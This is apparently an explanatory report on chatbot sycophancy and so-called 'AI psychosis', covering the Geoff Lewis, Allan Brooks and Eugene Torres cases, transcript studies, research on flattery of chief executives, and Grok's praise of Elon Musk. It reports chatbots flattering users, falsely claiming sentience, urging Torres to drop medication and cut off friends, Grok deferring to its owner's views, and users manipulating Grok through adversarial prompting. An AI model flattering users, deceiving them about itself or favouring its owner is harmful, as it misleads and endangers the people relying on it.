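He then posted screenshots of ChatGPT's replies to his questions about the system. *Geoff Lewis SCP Foundation Cyberpsychosis*, a user-submitted page on Know Your Meme, dates them to 17 July. Lewis wrote that he had mapped the system "over years" and that "over months, GPT independently recognized and sealed the pattern". By his own account, he held the belief before the chatbot confirmed it.

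Jason Calacanis, who hosts a podcast about start-ups, said he couldn't tell whether Lewis was doing performance art or going through an episode, and that someone needed to get him help. Max Spero, an AI entrepreneur, said this was the first time "AI-induced psychosis" had affected a well-respected and high-achieving person. The investor Austen Allred told Lewis that AI models tend to find connections to things that are not real. All three were reacting to a video and some screenshots. Wilkins's *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned That AI Use Is Leading to Psychotic Episodes* quotes Hish Bouabdallah, a software engineer who asked Lewis's friends and family to check on him.

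Lewis replied that the video "wasn't a collapse" but "clarity", and that people who couldn't control it had called it insanity, drugs or delusion. He also said he had "receipts". The Daily Dot's *I've never seen a mental illness accelerate so rapidly* quotes another post in which he said he had no current plans to release them. He did not respond to Futurism's requests for comment.

Lewis has kept his position. Bedrock still listed him as founder and managing partner in January 2026, and so did F4 Fund's *Bedrock*, an investor profile dated 1 September 2026. In September 2025 Bedrock (2025) announced that it was hiring Michael Liftik, a securities lawyer, as chief legal and governance officer. There is no known link between his appointment and the July posts. Bedrock's *After Performance* (2025), an unsigned memo from the following month, does not mention the posts or ChatGPT. It describes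 a firm in which "alignment is automatic", but this self-description does not show whether anyone at Bedrock shared or challenged what Lewis had said.

### How a prompt comes back as confirmation

Readers quickly noticed that ChatGPT's replies to Lewis resembled stories from the SCP Foundation, a website where volunteers write horror fiction in the form of classified reports. A typical story gives a monster an entry number, blacks out some details and lists "containment" measures. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Wilkins, pointed out that the site holds more than 30 million words, about thirty times as many as the Harry Potter series. A model trained on that much text in one style tends to answer in that style when a prompt resembles it.

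One of Lewis's prompts began "Return the logged containment entry involving a non-institutional semantic actor" and told ChatGPT to confirm a sealed classification and "exclude interpretive pathology". A language model produces text that plausibly follows its input, and the most plausible response to a command to retrieve a classified file is text that reads like a classified file. ChatGPT produced such a file, with the actor type given as "Non-institutional semantic actor" and the classification as "Sealed Classification Confirmed".

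Lewis had supplied both of those phrases. ChatGPT added details, such as the entry number RZ-43.112-KAPPA and the name "Mirrorthread" for the actor. These could look like independent knowledge, since Lewis's prompt did not contain them. The last part of the prompt also seems to have asked ChatGPT to leave out a competing explanation, that the person at the centre of the story was unwell. Howard's theory is that ChatGPT's replies then prompted Lewis, creating a self-reinforcing loop.

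Lewis invited doubters to prompt ChatGPT themselves, and some did. Tangermann's *It Doesn’t Take Much Conversation for ChatGPT to Suck Users Into Bizarre Conspiratorial Rabbit Holes* describes a three-stage test by an X user called David RSD.

1. He asked what the entry number referred to. ChatGPT replied that it knew of no such archive, that the format resembled fiction among other things, and that the document might be an internet hoax.
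2. He pasted in several of Lewis's posts and one of his prompts. A few messages later, ChatGPT wrote that the entry was sealed under a "Model Integrity Safeguard Act", which does not appear to exist.
3. He asked sceptical questions. ChatGPT replied that it had produced a "generated hypothetical reconstruction" and not a record from any institution.

Futurism's reporters also got ChatGPT to write similar containment logs without much trouble. If ChatGPT writes such a log for anyone who asks in the right style, it would have written one for Lewis whether or not the system existed, so the log is not evidence either way. Anyone who takes it as confirmation makes the same mistake as the naive user in Chandra and colleagues' model.

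David RSD's test used Lewis's own words, so it showed how easily ChatGPT could continue the story but not how the story began. Spero suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had helped keep the story going, but outsiders have been unable to check because Lewis posted only selected screenshots.

### Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres

Journalists know much more about Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, because he shared his transcript with The New York Times. It runs to about 3,000 pages, according to Futurism. Fortune (2025), covering a later analysis by the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, puts the conversation at more than a million words over 300 hours. It took place over 21 days, so Brooks averaged more than 14 hours a day.

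KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) gives Brooks's own account. For a couple of years he had asked ChatGPT about things like weight loss and whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog. In May 2025 he asked about pi, and the conversation drifted to the nature of mathematics. ChatGPT then told him he was creating a new framework for understanding the world.

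He doubted this at first, telling the chatbot that he had not finished high school. It replied that this was probably an advantage because it gave him a unique perspective. He came to believe that his mathematics could break encryption, that he had found a message from aliens and that ChatGPT was sentient.

Brooks then tried to warn government authorities in the United States and Canada. Nobody answered, and he became less certain. He put ChatGPT's claims to Google's Gemini, which eventually responded that they were impossible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it finally replied that none of it was real. Brooks, who said he had no history of mental illness, had suicidal thoughts afterwards and went into therapy.

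Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant, also began with routine office tasks. eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* reports that the tone of the replies changed when he asked about simulation theory, the idea that reality is an illusion run by an outside intelligence. ChatGPT told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within. It suggested that he leave his friends and change his medication, and recommended ketamine. According to Tom's Hardware, it told him he would fly if he jumped from a 19-storey building.

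Chandra and colleagues note that Torres, who also had no reported history of mental illness, came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him but continued to spiral. He was still talking to it when The New York Times published his story in June 2025. Brooks escaped his own spiral after testing his belief on people and on a second chatbot, whereas Torres had been encouraged to cut himself off from the people most likely to object.

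### Transcripts and interviews from 2026

Larger collections of transcripts suggest that these exchanges share features. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, an average of more than 20,000 each. The researchers described 28 behaviours, had a language model check every message for them, and labelled 560 messages by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's labels scored 0.57 against the researchers' labels, and the researchers' labels scored 0.61 against one another's.

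Markers of sycophancy appeared in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages, while 15.5 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages may keep people chatting, or they may become more likely the longer people chat.

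Moore and colleagues selected people who had been harmed and left out logs that contained no sign of delusions, so their figures describe what spirals look like but not how often heavy use leads to one. The study also did not compare these people with ordinary users, and chatbots may flatter people nearly as often in conversations that end well.

Most of these conversations took place with older models, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer models on 677 excerpts from the conversations of 18 people who had reported spirals, and the models' replies still showed behaviour characteristic of delusional spirals. The test starts in the middle of conversations that had already gone wrong, so it resembles the second stage of David RSD's experiment more than the first. It shows that current models can still continue a spiral, which is easier than starting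 one.

*Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine people from an online community for those who had been through a spiral. An ambitious executive would recognise several of the themes. One participant said that the chatbot "plays on the thing that you strive most", which was discovery, visibility and validation. Participants rejected the concerns of those around them, including their families. One said chatbots made work too productive to stop using them, and another had tried to use the chatbot to help analyse the spiral itself.

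### How common such episodes are

No published figure shows how many people have had a delusional spiral, and the available counts measure different things. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Many may already have been ill and would have shown the same signs in emails to a friend. The estimate may also miss people whose false beliefs sound like a research project or a business plan.

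A count from psychiatric records is far smaller. Moore and colleagues cite a study by Olsen and colleagues, which reviewed a large sample of psychiatrists' notes from Denmark and found 38 patients whom chatbot use may have harmed. The count leaves out people who never saw a psychiatrist, and psychiatrists may not ask about chatbots or write down the answer.

The Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, supplied some of the transcripts that Moore and colleagues studied. Support groups provide a third count. CBS News' *These people turned to ChatGPT for information* describes one group for people who have had spirals and another for their friends and relatives, with more than 300 members in total. That figure includes the friends and relatives, and it omits people who had spirals but did not join.

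OpenAI's estimate still gives a rough sense of scale for a leadership group. If five executives were typical users, the chance that at least one of them would show such signs in a given week would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0007)^5 = 0.0035, or about 1 in 290

No one knows whether executives are typical users. But even if severe cases were several times more common among them, a leadership group would still be much more likely to include people whom a chatbot had made slightly too sure of an ordinary plan than to include a severe case.

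### Disputes over the label and the cause

"AI psychosis" is a press label, not a diagnosis. In psychiatry, a delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. Psychosis is a broader condition in which delusions occur with hallucinations, disorganised thought and speech, and difficulty functioning. Moore and colleagues, whose team includes a psychiatrist, prefer "AI delusions" because it names a symptom without implying a diagnosis. Yang and colleagues also object to using one colloquial label for "a heterogeneous set of experiences". The label can cover someone who falls in love with a chatbot, someone who believes he has broken encryption, and someone with a long-standing psychotic illness who now talks to ChatGPT about it.

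A related dispute is whether chatbots cause these episodes or only feed them. The technology writer Gruber (2025) accepted that ChatGPT's answers had fed Torres's paranoia and delusions, but saw no evidence that they had caused them. People have built delusions around new technology for more than a century. A paper from 1919 describes patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them.

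Keith Sakata, who works in medicine in the San Francisco Bay Area, has reported treating at least 25 people for what he calls AI-related psychosis. National Geographic's *What is AI-induced psychosis?* reports that he attributes their condition to lack of sleep and drug use, together with chatbots that kept validating their beliefs. Such vulnerabilities may not appear in a person's medical history. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 14 hours a day is probably sleeping badly, so heavy use could itself create one of the conditions that make a spiral more likely.

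Jared Moore, the lead researcher on the transcript study, told National Geographic that language models "precipitate" such episodes and are different in kind from television or radio because they respond to each person immediately. The transcripts show this difference, since a television could not have answered Brooks's remark about high school. It is harder to establish whether chatbots cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Researchers would have to follow similar people with and without heavy chatbot use and compare how many developed delusions.

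The distinction matters a great deal for treatment and lawsuits but less for a company, because an adviser that strengthens a leader's existing mistake can do as much damage as one that invents a new one. Lewis's own chronology, with years of mapping followed by months of confirmation, would fit the first case.

### What the case suggests about leaders

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, wrote that the case contradicted the idea that such things only happen to people of low status. If ChatGPT contributed as he and others inferred, wealth and a network full of AI experts did not protect Lewis. He also had more reason than most people to know the product, since his firm had invested in it since 2021. But a single case cannot show whether leaders are at greater or lesser risk than other people, and Lewis's was far more visible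 than most because he had a large audience.

Brooks talked to ChatGPT for about 100 hours a week, while the executives in the National Bureau of Economic Research survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. At that rate, an executive would need almost four years to reach Brooks's total. Lewis has not disclosed how long he spent using ChatGPT.

His case is also weak evidence about groups, because it concerns one man and there is no sign that Bedrock's partners adopted his claims or made an investment because of them. People in his industry noticed within days that something was wrong and said so publicly. The last of the four links therefore seems to have failed, at least outside the firm.

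However, noticing a problem does not correct it. In the video, Lewis had already attributed his partners' pauses and his contacts' veiled questions to the system. Someone who believes this will expect other people to doubt him, so their doubts cannot count against the belief and may even seem to support it. ChatGPT answered Brooks's early doubt in a similar way, by presenting his lack of schooling as a qualification. Milder forms occur in business. If an executive tells her chatbot that the finance director opposes the merger, it may reply that visionary plans often meet resistance from cautious colleagues, and his next objection will then sound like confirmation.

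Colleagues also noticed because the claims were so strange. A claim that a hidden system has killed 12 people alarms those who hear it, but a forecast that a merger will save $400 million instead of $250 million sounds like normal business optimism. Even strange beliefs can go unnoticed, though. James, another ChatGPT user who spoke to KIOS, spent $900 on a computer to free the chatbot from OpenAI. His friends knew he was excited about an AI project but did not know how deeply he believed in it.

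James recognised his own situation when he read about Brooks in the newspaper, and Brooks recognised his after he took the claims to Gemini. In both cases the correction came from a source that had not taken part in the original conversation. An executive could do something similar by describing the merger to a different model in a new conversation, as somebody else's plan. But Brooks turned to Gemini only after the authorities' silence made him less certain, and an executive who feels sure of her plan has little reason to ask again.

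## Chief executives, flattering subordinates and the charge of "AI psychosis"

Few chief executives will have an episode like the one people feared in Geoff Lewis's case, but most have colleagues who flatter them. Economists and management researchers studied this flattery long before chatbots existed. Unlike the chatbot research, their work has data on real leaders, what they decided and how their companies did afterwards.

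### Why a sensible employee agrees with the boss

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that the way a company rewards its staff can produce flattery in anyone, not only in people of weak character. This happens when nobody can check an employee's work against the truth. The savings from a merger, for example, may take years to appear, but the company still wants its finance director to work hard on estimating them. It therefore pays him according to how good the chair thinks his estimate is, and she can only compare it with her own rougher figure. As the economist Robin Hanson explains in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the finance director then gains by finding out what the chair thinks, even though this tells her nothing new about the merger.

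Suppose his study puts the savings at $100 million a year, with a typical error of $30 million. The chair's private estimate has a typical error of $40 million. A colleague tells him that the chair's estimate is about $200 million, and the colleague's guesses are typically off by $50 million. His bonus depends on how close his report comes to the chair's estimate.

His study suggests that her figure is near $100 million, give or take $50 million (√(30² + 40²) = 50). The colleague's tip suggests $200 million, also give or take $50 million. Because the two estimates are equally precise, his best report is halfway between them, at $150 million. Without the tip he would have reported his study's finding of $100 million, so the bonus distorts his report only once he learns something about her opinion.

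Suppose that the chair's figure really is $200 million and that she takes his report as honest. If she weights the two figures by their reliability (0.64 for his and 0.36 for hers), she arrives at:

0.64 × 150 + 0.36 × 200 = $168 million

An honest report would have lowered her estimate to $136 million. She also sees a gap of $50 million between the two estimates instead of $100 million, so she has less reason to order another study.

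Prendergast found that a company may do best to give up performance pay in such cases. An employee on a fixed salary gains nothing by slanting his report, but he also has less reason to work hard on it. When employees want to conform, more decisions also tend to move up to the boss.

Hanson thinks the theory leaves something out, because a boss who wanted an honest estimate would hide her opinion until the report was in, yet bosses with yes men usually make their opinions clear. He suggests that these bosses want to show dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. Pay is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

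The human ratings used to train a chatbot are like the finance director's bonus, and the opinion a user reveals in her message is like the colleague's tip.

### Flattery and 451 chief executives

Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, tested whether flattery harms the leaders who receive it. In January 2001 they sent questionnaires to the chief executives of 1,350 American companies with sales of more than $100 million. They received 572 replies and kept 451, excluding chief executives who left within three years and those for whom too few directors had replied. They also had replies from 3,135 directors and senior managers who dealt with the chief executives.

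The researchers asked these colleagues how often in the past year they had paid the chief executive a compliment that slightly exaggerated his or her insight on a strategic issue. The average was 3.64 times. Colleagues also reported overstating their agreement on a strategic issue an average of 3.31 times. The chief executives' own counts of the compliments closely matched their colleagues', so the executives had noticed the praise, though perhaps not the exaggeration.

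To measure self-regard, the researchers asked chief executives to rate their own strategic judgement and leadership against other heads of large companies, on a scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". Colleagues rated them on the same scale, and the gap between the two ratings showed how far the chief executives overrated themselves. The researchers then measured how much each company changed its spending, debt and range of products over the next two years, and compared its financial results with those of its industry.

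Chief executives who received more flattery also overrated themselves more. Those who overrated themselves changed their strategy less when results were poor, and companies that changed less did worse afterwards. Among companies with poor results, one standard deviation more flattery raised the chance that the board would dismiss the chief executive by 64 per cent, for example from 10 per cent to about 16 per cent.

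The researchers did not assign flatterers to chief executives at random, so the results could arise because vain people attract more compliments. The main results held after they controlled for a measure of narcissism and, for the 313 chief executives with the data, for earlier overrating. Vanity is therefore a less likely explanation, but still a possible one. The correlation between flattery and overrating was also modest, at 0.24, which means that flattery accounts for about 6 per cent of the differences in overrating. The dismissal result is weaker still, because it depends on a chain of several estimated steps.

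Park and colleagues found no significant link between flattery of chief executives and how often coworkers passed on negative information about performance, competitors and the strategy itself. The flattery seems to have changed how the chief executives interpreted bad news. In Rathje and colleagues' political experiments, by contrast, one-sided facts did more than validation to make opinions extreme. The two findings are compatible if praise mainly raises a leader's opinion of herself and selected facts mainly raise her opinion of the plan. A sycophantic chatbot can both praise a leader and select facts that favour her plan.

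Subordinates made up only a small share of the possible flatterers. The effects of flattery came mainly from directors and managers at other companies, whom chief executives probably regard as experts. Favourable press coverage had no separate effect once the researchers accounted for flattery, perhaps because chief executives think less of journalists' judgement. Praise from a chatbot may therefore matter more to a leader who sees the chatbot as an expert than to one who sees it as a typing aid.

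### How a chatbot differs from a flattering colleague

At the study's average rate, a chief executive with 20 such colleagues would hear about 73 exaggerated compliments a year, or fewer than two a week. A sycophantic chatbot could match that in one evening and is available at any hour.

When a deputy calls a weak plan brilliant in a meeting, somebody else may object, and the others may think the chief executive naive if she rewards him for it. A private conversation with a chatbot has neither check. People also tend to see a chatbot as neutral, as the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did when they called sycophantic replies "objective". Human flatterers have to work to give that impression. Park and colleagues describe managers who disguised praise as a request for advice, or first mentioned a church or political party they shared with the chief executive.

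The management consultant Gustavo Razzetti, quoted in Computer Weekly's *How can enterprise AI be made less sycophantic?*, compares AI to the "yes man" in meetings. The comparison fits a chatbot's advice better than the motive behind it. A chatbot does not want a promotion or a seat on another company's board, has no reason to fear the boss, and bears no grudge. By contrast, managers in later research by Westphal, covered in Daily Herald's *Bosses, be warned*, said they had bad-mouthed their chief executives to journalists, and those chief executives tended to receive more negative coverage.

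The company behind the chatbot does have a motive to make it agreeable, because a chief executive who pays for an AI service is a customer the company wants to keep happy. Computer Weekly reports that when users objected in August 2025 that GPT-5 was less agreeable, OpenAI promised to make later versions "warmer and friendlier".

### Why the chatbot could be the more candid adviser

A chatbot could still give a chief executive franker advice than a deputy would, because she can keep her opinion from it. The finance director in the example reported honestly until he heard about the chair's opinion. A chief executive can hardly hide her opinions from deputies she meets every day. But she can open a new chatbot conversation with memory switched off, paste in one valuation that favours the merger and one that opposes it, and ask which contains the worse mistakes. If she does not reveal her preference,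 the model has much less to agree with.

She can also ask an AI for the case against her plan without putting anyone's career at risk, whereas a deputy who receives the same request has to guess whether she means it. Even when users revealed their leaning in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 38 per cent of the considerations that the standard model raised went against it. A deputy whose bonus depends on matching her view might raise no objections.

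This depends on her wanting criticism, and a chief executive who prefers agreeable deputies may also prefer an agreeable chatbot. The deputy also knows things she may not think to tell the chatbot, such as which of the rival firm's managers are about to leave. And if she ignores his objection, he can take it to the board, whereas only she sees the chatbot's objection.

Some human advice avoids both problems. In Park and colleagues' data, chief executives changed strategy more if they had sought advice from managers who were not their friends or who had a different professional background. Those advisers probably had less reason to please them and more new things to tell them.

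### Levie's claim about chief executives

In May 2026 "AI psychosis" became a jibe at executives as well as a label for delusions. Aaron Levie, co-founder and chief executive of the document-management software company Box, wrote on X that chief executives are "uniquely prone to AI psychosis" because they are far from the "last mile" of work, the checking and repair that turn an AI system's output into something a company can rely on. Maruccia (2026) dates the post to 24 May in *Tech executives are suffering from "AI psychosis," says Box CEO*.

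Levie gave two examples. A chief executive might make an impressive product prototype with AI but not have to review the code or fix its faults before customers use it. She might also generate a contract but not have to verify its terms or connect it to the company's earlier contracts. In both cases, she sees what he called the "happy path" and overlooks "the next 10 or 20 things" that have to happen.

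Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Are Apparently Suffering From AI Psychosis* quotes the TechCrunch article that helped to spread the remark, which suggested that delusions about AI might be one reason for mass layoffs at a time of record revenues. *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering from 'AI psychosis'* (Angelo, 2026) made the same connection. The website builder Wix had just laid off 1,000 people, a fifth of its staff, partly because of AI, and Meta had cut 10 per cent of its workforce. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas had counted 49,135 layoffs attributed to AI since January, close to the 55,000 in all of 2025.

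Levie's remark supports this use only indirectly, because the passage that Masnick (2026) quotes at length in *CEOs Who Think AI Replaces Their Employees Are Just Bad CEOs* does not mention layoffs. Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, agreed with Levie about distance but called the label "AI psychosis" extremely misleading. Within three months, readers had sent him four examples of chief executives who emailed all their staff to praise AI tools and demand that everybody use them. He thought most companies that blamed AI for large layoffs had hired too many people and preferred an explanation that investors would like.

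Wilkins, in *Influential Tech Founder Says His Peers Are Suffering From Mass AI Psychosis*, proposed "organizational blindness" as a better name than "AI psychosis" and blamed the problem on distance and the pursuit of profit. He noted that believing in AI hype is very different from Lewis's belief that a hidden system was targeting him. Sam Altman of OpenAI is among those who accuse companies of "AI washing", or using AI to justify cuts they want to make for other reasons.

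### Delusion, excuse or pressure

Angelo cites a study by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Among those who had tried AI or autonomous technology, 80 per cent reported job cuts, and companies made the cuts whether or not the technology was producing returns. Angelo reads this as a sign that the layoffs were partly for show. But a chief executive who sincerely overrated AI would also cut jobs before any returns arrived, so the study does not show which executives were sincere. Internal forecasts would help settle this, because a company that needed an excuse for layoffs would have no reason to believe its own figures.

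A third possibility is that chief executives sound surer than they are. *C-Suite Leaders Admit Overstating Confidence in Their AI Strategy, New Survey Finds* (2026) is a press release from the AI consultancy KUNGFU.AI and Wakefield Research, which ran the survey. Of 300 senior American executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, 74 per cent said they had projected more confidence in their AI strategy than they felt. Nearly four in five also said their companies had shortened or overlooked testing to move faster. The results suggest pressure more than delusion, because deluded people don't usually know that they are exaggerating. However, the survey did not ask specifically about layoffs, and KUNGFU.AI benefits if executives conclude that they need advice.

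Levie has his own interests in AI. Maruccia describes him as a regular promoter of it on X and an active investor in the field. In June, The News International's *Box CEO says AI is driving hiring, not layoffs* (2026) reported that Box had created 13 new job categories because of AI and was heading for more than 3,000 employees. By November he was forecasting that teams that redesign their work around AI could produce up to ten times as much, according to IBTimes UK's *Box CEO Aaron Levie Warns AI Could Create 10X Productivity Gap* (2026). The forecast is consistent with his post, since in both the gains depend on the work around the AI system. But someone closer to that work would want to check the tenfold figure.

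He also gave no evidence for the word "uniquely". Investors, consultants and ministers are often just as far from the last mile, and nobody appears to have compared these groups.

### Why distance is a separate problem from sycophancy

Levie's mechanism would work even if the chatbot were completely frank. The prototype in his example does run, so it can impress the person who made it without any flattery, and she then mistakenly judges the whole job by the part she saw.

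Suppose that a contract needs 20 more steps before the company can rely on it, and that an AI system gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors. The chance that it gets all of them right is:

0.95^20 = 0.36

Almost two in three contracts would contain a mistake, but a chief executive who watched one step succeed might expect nearly all of them to be sound.

The two problems also call for different remedies. Levie advises chief executives to use AI "a ton" to learn its limits as well as its strengths. This could reduce the effect of distance if they follow a task through to the end. Angelo cites a 2025 survey by the AI firm Rev in which heavy users ran into three times as many hallucinations, or invented facts, though people who ask more questions will see more mistakes. Heavy use might do little about sycophancy, or might make it worse by exposing the user to more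 agreement. The evidence is mixed, since weekly users of AI moderated their choices more than other people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

Sycophancy can be harder for executives to notice when they are far removed from the work being discussed. An executive who has never worked in a legal department may ask a chatbot whether the merged company could manage with half its lawyers, since AI can now draft contracts. If the reply lists five savings and one risk, she lacks the experience to see what is missing. The head of the legal department would probably notice at once, but he also has a job to protect, so she may discount his objection.

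### How often executives consult AI, and whether it changes their minds

The National Bureau of Economic Research survey is the best available measure of how much executives use AI. It found an average of 1.5 hours a week, but it does not show how much of that time they spent on important decisions. Other surveys come closer to answering that question but rely on executives' own accounts.

In the Charter survey, about a third of executives said they trusted AI over their own judgement, twice the share among other employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) treats this as evidence of "cognitive offloading", the habit of handing one's thinking to a tool.

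Brian Elliott, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to the pressure on executives to answer many questions at once, according to Sabah's *Üst düzey yöneticiler yapay zekaya neden kendilerinden daha çok güveniyor?* (2026), a Turkish newspaper report. AI lets executives appear quick and confident without mastering the details. They also have little fear that AI will take their jobs, while other employees worry more as their AI skills improve. Employees who feel threatened by AI have more reason to look for its mistakes, which may explain part of the gap.

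EconoTimes' *Confluent Director Says 62% of Executives Use AI in Decisions* reports higher figures. Leandro Galli, a director at Confluent, cited research in which 62 per cent of executives used AI to make decisions and 70 per cent of leaders second-guessed their own judgement when it conflicted with AI. He also cited a finding that 91 per cent would feel more confident with access to real-time insights. Confluent, which IBM owns, has an interest in these findings because it sells software that moves data in real time. "Use AI to make decisions" could mean anything from shortening a report to following a recommendation.

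If the 70 per cent figure is even roughly right, most leaders take a chatbot's objections seriously, and a model that objected to bad plans could do a lot of good. A sycophantic model would rarely object, so it would rarely lead them to second-guess themselves. Leaders can also second-guess a decision without changing it, and none of these surveys recorded what executives had planned before they consulted AI and what they did afterwards. The Nvidia experiment did record a change, but only in a forecast of one share price.

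Park and colleagues' method would suit the question. Researchers could ask several hundred chief executives how they use chatbots, have colleagues rate their judgement each year, and track what their companies do when results are poor. The study would probably take years, since the original followed its chief executives from 2001 to 2007. Researchers would also need the chat logs, because leaders who consider their chatbot objective can't reliably report how often it agrees with them.

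## Grok and Elon Musk: an adviser shaped by the person it flatters

Most chief executives use a chatbot that another company built, but Elon Musk owns xAI, the company that makes Grok. He also owns X, the social network where people can tag Grok in a post and get a public answer. Grok answers privately in its own app. In November 2025, the public version began ranking Musk above famous athletes, scientists and Jesus.

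### The praise of November 2025

Around 20 November, Grok told X users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, smarter than Albert Einstein and able to beat the boxer Mike Tyson, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Asked about the 1998 NFL draft, Grok said it would have picked Musk over the quarterback Peyton Manning. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reports that it also rated him better at resurrection than Jesus.

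PC Gamer's *Grok AI temporarily so sycophantic it claims Elon Musk is the best* reports that Grok insisted Musk could score four points in overtime at the Super Bowl. When a user asked it to elaborate, Grok gave no evidence, writing "data shows" followed by an unfilled placeholder for a relevant fact.

xAI deleted many of the posts. By Friday 21 November, Grok had stopped answering questions that compared Musk with other people, according to Henry Moore of the radio station LBC. Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting", which means writing messages that trick a model into behaving as its developer did not intend. When Engadget sent xAI questions about the episode, the company replied "Legacy Media Lies".

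### Whether users had manipulated Grok

Some of the evidence supports Musk. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter the Prompt* (2025), citing Rolling Stone, reports that users baited Grok with increasingly absurd questions. Many of the most embarrassing replies, including several obscene ones, went to people who were trying to get them. Users can also push Grok the other way. IBTimes UK (2026) reported that in August 2026 they exploited a loophole involving X profile descriptions to make it post obscene abuse about Musk.

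But plain questions also produced praise for Musk. The journalist Jules Suzdaltsev asked Grok to identify "the single greatest person in history", and it named Musk, according to MobileSyrup (2025). The Daily Beast also found that many prompts were open-ended. PC Gamer's account suggests users began asking obscene questions after they saw how readily Grok praised him. Baiting therefore explains the worst replies better than it explains Grok's readiness to praise Musk.

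By contrast, when The Verge's reporter asked the private version of Grok to compare Musk with James, it answered that James had "a significantly better physique". This was one question, and a chatbot's answers vary between attempts. Still, if training alone had taught the model to favour Musk, the private version should probably have favoured him too. The difference points to something specific to X, such as the instructions Grok received there or the posts it read. The Verge found nothing in xAI's published instructions that clearly explained the praise. Those instructions told Grok not to base its answers on beliefs stated by Musk, by xAI or in Grok's own past posts.

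The timing suggests another cause. From 1 to 14 November, xAI had tested early builds of a new model, Grok 4.1, on a growing share of its users, who preferred it to the old model in 64.78 per cent of blind comparisons. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, lists sycophancy and deception among the "concerning propensities" the company measures. On the sycophancy test, where lower is better, the previous model had scored 0.07. Grok 4.1 scored 0.19 when it reasoned before answering and 0.23 when it did not, as Gizmodo reported. The rate of deception also rose, from 0.43 to 0.49 with reasoning and 0.46 without, according to The Decoder.

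These scores measure agreement with the user, not praise of Musk. They could explain why Grok went along with absurd questions about him, but not why it named him when the user had not mentioned him. Researchers could separate agreement with the user from favouritism towards Musk by asking the same questions about another billionaire. Grok would be agreeing with the question if it also ranked Jeff Bezos above LeBron James, and favouring its owner if it did so only for Musk.

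### Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions

A few months earlier, users had caught Grok consulting its owner's views. In his blog post *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok's visible reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok 4 also tended to look up Musk's posts on abortion and American immigration.

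Grok did not always behave this way. For another user, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ignored the one-word limit and set out arguments for both sides in a table.

Willison found no instruction to consult Musk in Grok's system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. In that prompt, xAI instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. He guessed that Grok had connected the facts that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so looked to Musk when asked for its own opinion.

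xAI gave almost the same explanation on 15 July. It said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to "align itself with the company". The company added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". A similar line was in the published instructions during the November episode, so it did not prevent Grok from favouring Musk in other ways.

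*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) offers a possible reason why a model would favour its owner without being told to. It reports that models preferred whichever company matched the identity researchers had given them. Models told they were an invented chatbot called Kingo preferred Kingo's invented maker. The same pattern appeared more weakly for chief executives, whose fame also affected the results. A sentence as ordinary as "You are Grok 4 built by xAI" might therefore tilt a model towards Musk.

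Models do not always favour their makers. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post and estimated the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same estimate whether or not the post tagged OpenAI, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9 per cent lower when the post tagged Google.

Ownership alone does not make a chatbot flatter its owner. In January 2025, Grok's replies to users described Musk as not a good person, according to *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (Morris, 2025).

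### What staff can do without an order

In February 2025, users noticed a new line in Grok's published prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that "Elon was not involved at any point" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line after users complained.

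If that account is right, an employee tried to protect Musk's reputation without an order from him, much like the finance director who slants his report towards what he thinks the chair believes. Outsiders could spot the change and object because xAI published the prompt.

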